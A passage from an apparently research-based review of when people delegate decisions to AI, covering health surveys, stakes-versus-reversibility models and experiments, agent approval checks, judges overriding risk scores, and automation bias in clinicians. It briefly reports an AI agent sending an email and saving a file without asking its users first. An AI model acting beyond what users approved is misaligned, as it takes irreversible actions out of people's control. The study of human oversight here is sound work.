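But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval, an override or the final decision. This seems to conflict with Pew's results, where the most popular choice for translation was AI with human review. The question formats probably explain much of the difference. Pew listed human review as an option, and people may have seen it as a sensible compromise. In an open question, people can leave out things they take for granted, such as being able to stop the AI if it went wrong. Pew's figure may therefore overstate how much people care about review, and the 8.8% may understate it. The 8.8% may also miss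 the people most worried about losing control, because those who wanted no AI at all did not see the open question.

Workers also want to share tasks with AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* describes a study by Shao and colleagues (2025) of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an AI agent. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. Workers know parts of their jobs that the experts may overlook, but they also have a reason to protect those jobs, which they may soon lose if AI can do their tasks alone.

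The 2026 survey found a similar reluctance to delegate work tasks, which ranked sixth of the nine areas. Yet respondents would pay more to automate these tasks than any others, with a median of $15 for a one-time service. A person can value help with a task highly and still want to do part of it. Respondents would readily hand over travel tasks, but would pay a median of only $5.

### Stated comfort and reported use

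People's use of AI for health can look inconsistent with what they say about it. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable (Pew Research Center, 2026). Of the 1,919 respondents who used chatbots, half used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 39% used them to understand laboratory results. Chatbot users made up 55% of the sample before weighting, so a little over a quarter of American adults consult a chatbot about symptoms.

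The roughly 27% who consult chatbots about symptoms and the 30% who are comfortable with AI diagnosis could be largely the same people, so these totals do not prove that anyone is inconsistent. Only a breakdown of comfort among users and non-users would show whether many people consult chatbots despite saying they are uncomfortable with AI diagnosis.

The two questions also describe different uses of AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is taking advice, but a patient whose clinic uses AI for diagnosis may not know what the system contributed. A person could reasonably accept the first use and refuse the second.

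People also use chatbots for health advice without trusting them much. In Pew figures reported by the digital health publication DHInsights, 48% of users found the tools convenient, but only 18% thought their answers highly accurate. Convenience can be reason enough to ask a chatbot when a doctor's appointment is weeks away. In a separate survey by West Health and the polling company Gallup, 4% strongly trusted health advice from AI and another 29% somewhat trusted it. Most users are adding chatbots to their other sources rather than replacing doctors with them. In another Pew survey, of 5,111 adults, 85% got health information from healthcare providers at least sometimes and 22% from chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*.

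Openness to AI in healthcare has fallen while the use of chatbots has grown. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) describes a survey for Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center in which 42% of Americans were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed it could make care more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Pew found that 33% of adults had used a chatbot in August 2024, and that 55% of its unweighted sample had done so in June 2026.

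Ravi Tripathi, chief informatics officer at the medical centre, attributes the decline to the usual cycle of excitement and disappointment with new technology. Experience could also be responsible, since people who see a chatbot make mistakes may lose confidence in it, like the participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026), a market research survey of 1,043 Americans, provides some evidence against this. Trust in AI for healthcare fell from 52% in 2024 to 44%, but 88% of those who used it for health trusted it. These users made up 14% of the sample, so about 37% of everyone else must have trusted it. However, people disappointed by AI may have stopped using it and been counted as non-users. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to see whether experience increases or reduces trust.

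### Wording and samples

Estimates of how many Americans are comfortable with AI in their medical care vary widely. Pew's figure is 30%, and *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives one in four. But in a Gallup survey described in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026), over half were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, as long as a clinician could review and override them.

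Gallup's question seems to describe more delegation than Pew's, since the AI makes the decision, yet more respondents were comfortable with it. The most likely reason is the promise of an override. Pew's question, about AI in people's own healthcare, may have left respondents unsure whether a doctor would check the result, and some probably assumed that no one would. The surveys also had different samples, so the gap of more than 20 points can't be attributed to human review alone. A researcher could measure the effect of review by randomly assigning half of one sample a question that mentions it and the other half the same question without it.

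The phrases "human final review" and "review and override" do not specify whether a doctor spends ten minutes or ten seconds on each case. Respondents who picture a careful doctor are agreeing to a much closer review than a busy hospital may provide.

Even the best samples have weaknesses. Pew recruits its panel by post from randomly selected addresses, and 86% of the panel members it invited took part in the June 2026 survey. But the response rate falls to 3% when it includes people who declined to join the panel or later left it, according to Pasquini (2026), in *Methodology*. Pew weights the answers to match the population, which can correct for having too few young people, for example, but not for a difference in attitudes between the young people who join panels and those who don't. The official margin of error of 1.8 percentage points covers only random sampling error.

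The 289 people in the survey of everyday tasks were far less typical of the public. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. 62% had a positive view of AI and 54% used a language model at least once a day, so their average ratings probably overstate how much the general public would hand over to AI. The ranking of the nine task areas may be more reliable, because each person rated all of them, but people who have never used a chatbot might rank them differently.

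Respondents also lose nothing by answering carelessly. One was apparently willing to pay $200,000 for a one-time AI service, while the median was $10. The Karlsruhe donation experiments suggest that answers to hypothetical questions can come fairly close to real choices, at least for small sums. That is less reassuring for questions about serious illness, because healthy respondents may not know what they would want if they fell ill.

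## Whether willingness follows stakes and reversibility

Americans are more willing to let AI translate for a patient than decide an insurance claim, and in surveys they generally seem to prefer that people make the higher-stakes decisions. That preference isn't obviously right, because if an algorithm is more accurate, refusing it does the most harm where mistakes are most serious. The tasks in surveys also differ in more than their stakes, so experiments are a better way to find out whether stakes or reversibility affect people's willingness to delegate.

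### An expected-loss benchmark

Suppose a person knows how often the algorithm is right (pA) and how often the human is right (pH), and will lose an amount L if the decision is wrong. Choosing the algorithm then reduces the expected loss by:

gain from choosing the algorithm = (pA − pH) × L

If an algorithm is right 70% of the time and a human 60%, choosing the algorithm saves an average of €1 per decision when a mistake costs €10, and €1,000 when a mistake costs €10,000. Someone who would pay €5 to avoid dealing with an algorithm should choose the human when a mistake costs less than €50 and the algorithm when it costs more. People should therefore become more willing to use the algorithm as the stakes rise, unless their dislike of it grows along with the stakes.

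This calculation assumes that every mistake costs the full amount. In practice, people notice some mistakes in time and undo them. If r is the share of mistakes that someone catches and undoes, and c is the cost of undoing one, then:

expected loss = (1 − p) × [(1 − r) × L + r × c]

Suppose the loss from a mistake is L = 100 if it stands and c = 10 if someone catches and undoes it. The algorithm is right 70% of the time but works quickly and out of sight, so people catch and undo only 20% of its mistakes. Its expected loss is 0.3 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10) = 24.6. The human is right only 60% of the time, but colleagues catch and undo 60% of the mistakes, so the expected loss is 0.4 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10) = 18.4. Caution about the algorithm can therefore be rational even when it is right more often than the human. But a researcher who had told participants only the success rates would record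 choosing the human as aversion in the strict sense.

With these figures, the better choice also depends on the stakes. If undoing a mistake still costs 10, the algorithm has the lower expected loss when L is below 22.5, and the human does when L is above it. A careful person could therefore accept the algorithm for small matters and refuse it for large ones without disliking algorithms.

This result depends on people catching more of the human's mistakes than the algorithm's. If r and c are the same for both, the more accurate option is better at any stakes, and its advantage is larger when the decision is irreversible. In the example, if nobody can undo a mistake, the expected losses are 30 for the algorithm and 40 for the human. If people catch and undo 80% of either one's mistakes, the losses are 8.4 and 11.2. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to choose the more accurate option, whether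 that is the human or the algorithm.

Users may find r and c hard to estimate. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts AI agents' actions by reversibility, classes disclosure and unrepairable destruction as irreversible. Even an edit to a document can be awkward to undo. In one test, one method of undoing an agent's edit also erased a later change to a separate paragraph all four times, while another removed only the agent's edit. Undoing a mistake can therefore mean losing work people have done since, and the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more work they can lose.

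### Grave and trivial tasks

In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues described earlier, 143 German students knew that the algorithm was more reliable than the human expert. Each student considered one of six services. Failure could do grave harm in three of them (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) but would usually be trivial in the other three (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). The researchers expected students to think harder about the grave decisions and so to choose the algorithm more often in those cases.

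The students instead chose the algorithm less often when the stakes were higher, with 50.7% choosing it in the grave scenarios and 70.8% in the trivial ones. Before choosing, they had also rated the gravity of their scenario from 0 to 10. Each additional point was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of choosing the algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people refused the better option more often when failure would do the most damage.

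Worries about undoing mistakes gave students no financial reason to choose the expert. Their pay depended on a card draw, with a seven in ten chance of winning if they chose the algorithm and six in ten if they chose the expert, and nobody could reverse a losing draw. But choosing the expert cost them only 40 cents on average, whether the scenario concerned a brain scan or a recipe. Some students may have accepted that cost to answer as they would in real life, where a doctor might catch a mistake that a program would miss.

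The six scenarios differ in more than their gravity. Forecasters have used computers for decades, but self-driving cars were still unfamiliar in 2020. Some students may not have believed that the cars were as reliable as the instructions stated. The grave scenarios also raise moral questions that choosing a recipe doesn't.

To look for other explanations, Filiz and colleagues compared all ten ways of dividing the six scenarios into two groups of three. Only the division by gravity produced a statistically significant difference. Students were about equally willing to use the algorithm for everyday and unfamiliar tasks (p = 0.586), and for tasks that need human skills such as empathy and tasks that don't (p = 0.994). They were somewhat more willing where automation was already common (p = 0.056).

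However, six scenarios are too few to separate these explanations. Any other way of splitting them into two groups of three still puts two of the grave scenarios in the same group, so an effect of gravity could look partly like an effect of how common automation is, or the reverse. The students' own ratings do not solve the problem, because students who gave high ratings had often read about different tasks from those who gave low ratings.

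### One decision with different stakes

A better test keeps the decision the same and changes only what is at stake. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 150 students at the same university in spring 2024. The students imagined being managers at a large company who faced a complicated business decision. They chose whether to follow an experienced consultant, who was right in 60 of 100 such cases, or a specialised computer program, which was right in 70. Half read that the outcome would barely affect the company's turnover and profit, and the other half read that a wrong decision would dramatically reduce both and could end the company.

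The share of people who chose the consultant was 17.3% when little was at stake and 30.7% when the company's survival was at stake. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the data are compatible with an effect of anywhere from zero to about 27 percentage points. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment with six scenarios, and here it cannot be due to differences between medicine and cookery.

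The researchers emphasise the 99 business students, who may have found the situation more familiar. Among them, 11.5% chose the consultant when the stakes were low and 36.2% when they were high (p = 0.008). Among the 51 students from other faculties, the share was lower when the stakes were high (6 of 28, or 21.4%) than when they were low (7 of 23, or 30.4%). With so few people, this reversal may well be chance, but it is a reason not to rely on the business students' result alone.

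The students' own stakes were the same in both groups. A successful decision earned €1, so choosing the consultant cost them 10 cents on average even when the imaginary company faced ruin. The serious version may also have made the mistake less reversible as well as larger, because a company can make up a small loss of profit but may never recover from closing down. Some students may also have assumed that a consultant would notice a plan going wrong and warn them. In the benchmark's terms, that would give the human a higher r, which could make the consultant the sensible choice.

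Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, also varied the stakes within one situation, but found that higher stakes did not change how differently people reacted to mistakes by algorithms and by humans. The researchers recruited 880 people online and analysed the answers of 709. Participants read about John, whom a human or an algorithm had wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage, with mild or severe consequences for him. They found the mistake less acceptable, and had more negative feelings about it, when an algorithm had made it. They were also keener for someone to act on it, for example by improving the algorithm or no longer using it.

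These participants reacted to a mistake that had already happened and did not choose who should decide. A person could judge algorithms equally harshly for small and large mistakes and still want a human to make a high-stakes decision. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that severe mistakes damage algorithms' reputations more than people's, but it is weaker evidence about what people will delegate.

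*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* seems to count more directly against an effect of stakes. In its survey of everyday tasks, a task's consequences had almost no effect on willingness to delegate it. The estimates are fairly precise. For each additional point of perceived effect on other people's well-being, the 95% confidence interval for the change in automation runs from about −0.06 to 0.02 points. But the statistical model held trust in the AI constant, so if people delegate weighty tasks less because they trust AI less with them, the estimate would leave out that effect. Participants also rated how much a task's results matter, not how much harm a mistake would do. For example, learning a language may change someone's life, even though one bad exercise does little harm.

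### Moral weight and money at risk

Decisions with serious consequences are often moral decisions too. Utz, Wolfers and Göritz asked 1,127 German adults about using algorithms for different decisions, and found the least support in the scenario with the most moral weight, allocating ventilators to Covid-19 patients. According to the German research news service idw, this scenario also had the most serious consequences, while participants saw decisions about financial support and curfews as carrying less moral weight. Stakes and moral weight could therefore explain the result equally well. Participants were generally open to humans and algorithms working together, as long as the human had the last word.

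People's willingness to delegate a decision can also change when the decision itself stays the same. In four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore, Bigman et al. (2021) examined decisions about which Covid-19 patients to treat first. Participants favoured an algorithm more when the researchers emphasised inequality in medical outcomes. Patients' lives were at risk in either case, so the change probably came from hope that an algorithm would be less biased than a doctor.

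In all these studies the consequences fell on imaginary people. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) instead varied how much money participants themselves expected to lose. Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI system's opinion and could then change their answer. Some had fixed pay. Others read that for half of the reviews each wrong answer would take 10 cents off a possible $1 bonus, and for the rest it would take 80 cents off a possible $2 bonus.

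Participants with 80 cents at risk were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch to the right answer when the AI was correct, and about as likely to keep their own right answer when it was wrong. With only 10 cents at risk, participants gave in to wrong advice more often than those on fixed pay. Higher stakes seem to have made people more careful about the AI's advice without making them more hostile to it.

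The evidence for this is weak. The analysis covered 85 people, the effects were tiny, and participants were right about half the time whatever their pay, no better than guessing. Haduong and Smith rejected about three quarters of all submissions, for reasons such as inattention and the use of AI to write answers. In a second experiment, with 76 people, the AI highlighted the words its advice was based on, and the improvement with higher stakes was no longer clear. Participants took advice from the AI but made the final decision themselves, so the results may not apply to delegation. Haduong and Smith also describe contrary evidence from a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility led people to use AI advice less appropriately.

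### Reversible and irreversible actions by an agent

Direct tests of reversibility are scarce. The closest is a small study by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, in which 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student had it carry out five tasks and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers had chosen the tasks to differ in stakes and reversibility:

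| Task | Stakes | Reversible | Trust in the agent | Wish for it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a payment deadline | Low | Yes | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Comparing internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Checking an assignment before submission | High | No | 3.80 | 2.40 |

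Students rated the assignment check much like the low-stakes tasks, although it should have worried them most if they were responding mainly to the stakes. They trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with the assignment check, and felt far more strongly that the agent should ask first.

The researchers classed the assignment check as irreversible because submitting the wrong file could cost a student marks. But the agent only identified the file, and the student could look at it before submitting. The email was the only task in which the agent itself did something irreversible, so the ratings are consistent with people responding to reversibility.

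These findings also fit other explanations. The email was the only task in which the agent contacted another person, and students rated its result as the least successful of the five (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the others), so lower trust may partly reflect a worse result. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate irreversibility from visibility to other people or from the type of action. They conclude only that high stakes alone don't produce this reaction.

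All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email and still thought it should have paused for a person to review the text. The researchers call this discomfort with an action that a user might not have approved "delegation regret", even if the agent did it well. Reversible actions can also cause it. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without mentioning it, although they could delete the file in seconds.

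After the session, the students agreed that the agent was better suited to low-stakes tasks than to high-stakes ones (4.05 out of 5), although their ratings of the individual tasks had not followed the stakes. Asking only the general question would have suggested that stakes mattered most.

The benchmark shows why a user might reasonably demand approval for an email but not for a file search. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, and a mistake causes a loss of 100, or 10 if someone undoes it. If nobody can undo mistakes, the expected loss is 5, and a check beforehand that catches 80% of them saves 4. If people later catch and undo 90% of mistakes, the expected loss is 0.95, and the same check saves 0.76. If the check takes time worth 1 to the user, they should insist on it in the irreversible case and skip it in the reversible one.

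People notice when a system makes recovery easier. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), 37 participants watched the same recorded work by an AI agent with two systems for controlling it. They rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with the system built for stopping and correcting the agent, compared with 4.63 for an ordinary conversational system. These ratings cover only how much control participants felt they had, not whether they would be willing to delegate more.

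### When users want to check an agent's steps

People may want to check an agent's work even when they can undo all of it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The agents asked for confirmation either only at the end or also at points along the way. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

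Zhou and colleagues used a model to place the checks where they would minimise the user's expected time. At each check, the user reviews the result so far. If it is wrong, the user finds and corrects the first wrong step, and the agent repeats everything from that point. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in the first of eight shopping steps, each taking 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent needs 160 seconds to redo them all. Checking after the second step reduces that to 40 seconds.

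The intermediate checks shortened the tasks by 13.5% on average, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent erred early, but added 4.5% when it erred late. The agents were also unreliable. A shopping agent that gets each step right 87.5% of the time has about a one in three chance of completing eight steps without a mistake. People might want fewer checks from a more reliable agent, as several participants in the researchers' preliminary interviews suggested.

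In this experiment, participants could undo every mistake they found, and all they lost was the time this took, which is c in the benchmark. Their preference for intermediate checks therefore cannot be evidence that they feared irreversible harm. They may have preferred these checks only because correcting a mistake early takes less time, or because searching a long record of steps is tiring. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible mistakes, such as permanently deleting a file, to future research.

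Participants said they wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, but were content with one at the end for trivial tasks, such as adding groceries to a cart. However, they often misjudged where mistakes were likely. Many considered the shopping task trivial, although agents frequently failed at it. Expected loss depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, so people who decide how often to check based only on a task's importance will check too rarely where an agent makes many small mistakes.

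### Permission to share personal data

Decisions about sharing personal data offer another way to separate stakes from reversibility, because people can rarely take back information they have disclosed. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 Americans for a scenario experiment in which participants trained an imaginary AI assistant. For each data request, participants could always allow sharing, allow it once and be asked again, refuse once, or refuse permanently.

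On average, participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and 22.2% of finance requests. A company cannot unlearn someone's taste in films or their bank balance, so differences in reversibility are unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in the harm that misuse could do are a more plausible reason. But the order does not follow possible harm exactly. Health and fitness came second, at 48.9%, ahead of travel and shopping, although medical information can be very sensitive.

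When the stakes were higher, some people refused and others asked the assistant to consult them each time:

| Tool requesting data | Always share | Share once, then ask again | Refuse, once or permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film database | 58.3% | 33.7% | 8.0% |
| Banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 24.5% |

Standing permission was about 33 percentage points lower for banking than for the film database. Roughly half of that difference came from more refusals and half from more one-off permissions, which let people use the assistant but still decide each time.

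People were also cautious about particular details, withholding passport information in 54.0% of requests and a child's name in 65.1%, sometimes even when the assistant needed the information for the task. But when they wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of unnecessary data, they shared it about 78% of the time. The requests were hypothetical and came with a warning to be careful, and people who face many real prompts may become less attentive.

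### Stakes, reversibility and what comes with them

Stakes probably have some effect of their own on whether people choose an algorithm, but it seems modest. Even when the imaginary company's survival was at risk, 69% of students chose the computer program. The gap was 20 percentage points between grave and trivial tasks but 13 for the business decision, so other differences between the tasks may have widened the first gap. The samples are too small to be sure.

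Beliefs about accuracy, the main influence on delegation in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, probably contribute to the apparent effect of stakes. If people expect algorithms to be worse at driving or diagnosis, they may refuse them for that reason and appear to be responding to the stakes. People in the experiment delegated travel planning more often than grammar checking, although a badly planned trip usually has worse consequences than a grammar mistake. The participants were not going to take the trips, but the result shows that people are not always less willing to delegate tasks that seem more important.

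Familiarity with a task seems to make little difference, since the students in the six-scenario experiment were no more willing to delegate everyday tasks than unfamiliar ones. Familiarity with automation may matter more, since the same students were somewhat more willing to delegate tasks that computers already did. But people first automate the tasks that machines do well, so the students may have been responding to the accuracy they expected.

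Human contact is harder to rule out as an explanation. Serious medical and legal decisions usually involve a conversation with a doctor or a judge, and the surgical patients described earlier preferred contact with a physician over better information. The consultant experiment offered little such contact, and the effect of stakes there was fairly small. But none of the experiments described here held the stakes constant while varying whether people could talk to someone.

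Reversibility seems to affect whether people want to approve an action first more than whether they choose a human or an algorithm to do it, though this judgement rests largely on 20 students and one email. The students wanted the agent to show them the email before sending it, but they did not ask for a human secretary instead. This makes sense under the benchmark, because a check is most useful just before an irreversible step, while a less accurate human would only make an irreversible mistake more likely.

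An experiment could separate stakes from reversibility by having participants use their own earnings to buy a train ticket, with the help of a software agent whose success rate is known. The ticket would cost either $20 or $500, and participants could cancel it for free within a day or not at all. They could let the agent buy it, ask to approve the purchase first, or pay a human agent instead. If only the price changed their choices, they would be responding to stakes. If they readily delegated the $500 purchase when they could cancel it, but wanted to approve even the $20 one when they could not, reversibility would matter more.

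## Whether people keep checking systems in use

The students who watched an agent send an email wanted to approve the email first, and in surveys many Americans accept AI in healthcare only if a human reviews its work. Human review protects people only if reviewers keep checking carefully after many cases. Court records, hospital data and the logs of software agents provide some evidence on whether they do, mostly from people doing their real jobs, often over months or years. But other things changed over the same periods, and the reviewers were judges, doctors and programmers, who may behave differently from the general public.

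### Weaker attention and justified trust

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may have stopped looking, or may be supervising a system that is nearly always right. The approval rate cannot distinguish the two. Let q be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer stops unnecessarily. Then:

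approval rate = 1 − [q × h + (1 − q) × f]

Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer never rejects a correct one. A reviewer who catches every mistake approves 99% of outputs, one who catches 10% of mistakes approves 99.9%, and one who never looks approves 100%. To tell these reviewers apart, researchers have to measure h, either by planting mistakes or by finding out later which outputs were wrong.

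Checking less can also be sensible, because a check is worth less when mistakes are rare or can be undone. If a mistake costs $100 and a check catches 80% of mistakes, each check saves $8 on average when the system is wrong 10% of the time, but only $0.80 when it is wrong 1% of the time. If each check takes $1 of a reviewer's time, the reviewer should check everything the first system does and nothing the second does. People who check less because mistakes are rare or do little harm are justified in trusting the system, but if they still appear to be checking and catch a smaller share of the mistakes, their attention has weakened.

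### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a risk assessment, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or to miss a court date. Most of these scores come from simple checklists that add up points for facts such as earlier convictions. The score is advice to the judge, who makes the decision.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which introduced a statewide risk score in July 2002 for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offences. Its designers set a cutoff to identify the 25% of defendants least likely to reoffend. For these defendants, the court form recommended diversion, meaning probation or a shorter jail term in place of the usual sentence. Judges granted diversion in 44% of cases where the form recommended it and 16% of cases where it did not.

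The score still influenced sentences. Defendants just on either side of the cutoff were similar, but those on the high-risk side were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Most convictions came from plea agreements, so prosecutors helped make many of these decisions. Officials told the researchers that courts were less likely to complete the score when a prosecutor had already negotiated a fixed sentence.

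Judges' departures from the score favored young defendants. Among defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older ones. Youth counts heavily against a defendant in the score, because young people reoffend more. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only 9. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so judges were pursuing an aim that the score leaves out. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 percentage points.

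Judges' discretion did not help every defendant. When the score did not recommend diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant it to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

If judges departed from the score because they noticed its mistakes, their departures should have followed some better measure of risk. Stevenson and Doleac made their own predictions of reoffending from court records and found no link between those predictions and judges' departures. Judges may have known things about a defendant that the records leave out, but the outcomes are little evidence of it. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

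Virginia's judges also used the score less over time. The share of recommended defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and most later estimates were too small to distinguish from zero. Training and novelty may have drawn attention to the score at first, or judges may have tried it and not found it useful. The second explanation is plausible because reoffending is so hard to predict that even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation. One judge compared using the score to going to a psychic, and in a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered it.

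Kentucky's judges set bail in phone calls that last a few minutes, during which a court employee describes the case and gives the defendant's risk level. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges not demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up about 90% of cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges had previously released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) estimates that the recommendation raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

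Judges still overrode most recommendations against money bail, which they could do with a few words on the phone. Albright calculates that if judges had always followed the recommendations, 94.8% of white defendants and 91.5% of Black defendants would have avoided money bail, but only 46% and 36.7% did. Judges must therefore have overridden the recommendation for at least 51% of the white defendants and 60% of the Black defendants who received it.

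The recommendation gave judges little new information, since they could already see the risk levels and seem to have used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation alone raised releases without money bail by 30 to 40% among defendants near the cutoff. Albright attributes this to protection from blame, since a judge can point to the legislature's advice if a released defendant commits a crime.

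Several judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac much the same. After Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, the incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points, even though the score could only lengthen the recommended sentence. A low score may have made a lenient sentence easier to defend. Judges who follow a score may therefore value its protection from blame more than its accuracy.

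In Kentucky, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Across the state, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Most of the gap came from differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. Once Albright allowed for each judge responding differently, the racial gap shrank by three quarters, and what remained could have been due to chance.

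An earlier study by Megan Stevenson covered more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky. According to the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), it found that the 2011 law changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in pretrial release, and that both changes eroded as these judges also returned to their previous habits.

In both states the algorithm lost influence over time and the humans kept deciding, which is the reverse of automation bias. But a judge who often overrides a score is not necessarily checking it well. McKay points out that judges can see only one kind of mistake. They find out when someone they released commits a crime, but a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to show that release would have been safe. This feedback encourages judges to override lenient advice and teaches them little about when the advice is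 wrong.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Clinicians can also err in the other direction, by accepting advice they should have rejected. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies of people using automated advice, many in healthcare. In the studies whose results they could combine, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. If clinicians made mistakes in 20% of such cases on their own, they would make them in about 25% with wrong advice.

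The same researchers later gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios. The doctors chose a treatment, saw a computer's advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. In 5.2% of cases they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. But they corrected their own mistakes more often than that, and overall accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points, so they were right to give the advice some weight.

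Experience partly protects people from accepting a system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast scans looked. Each scan was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten scans with correct ratings, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong ratings.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
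|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's ratings were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have noticed how much the less experienced radiologists depended on the system. When the AI was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The test was artificial, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers and 30% of the ratings in the main set were wrong. The radiologists also had very little time to learn how far they could trust the system. The results show that a confident suggestion can mislead a trained radiologist, but not whether radiologists become more or less careful over years of use.

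### Endoscopists after three months with AI

A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined whether doctors lose skill when they work with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

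Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used data from four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had AI assistance. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after it. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

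Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it.

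Other changes that winter could have lowered the detection rate, because the study did not randomly assign doctors or centres to be exposed to AI and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. For example, the workload grew. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, and doctors find less when they are hurried.

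The examinations with AI also give reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, below the original 28.4%. AI assistance usually raises detection, so a fall even with assistance suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that conditions had worsened for everyone. If so, only part of the 6-point drop reflects a change in the doctors. Three months also seems short for a doctor to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, though it may be long enough to form a habit of waiting for the system to mark something.

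The study measured how doctors performed without AI and did not test whether they noticed the system's mistakes. The two are related, because a growth the system misses will go unnoticed unless the doctor finds it unaided.

### Experienced programmers and auto-approval

Software agents leave much more detailed records of supervision than courts or hospitals do. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs programs. When Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* appeared in February 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval instead.

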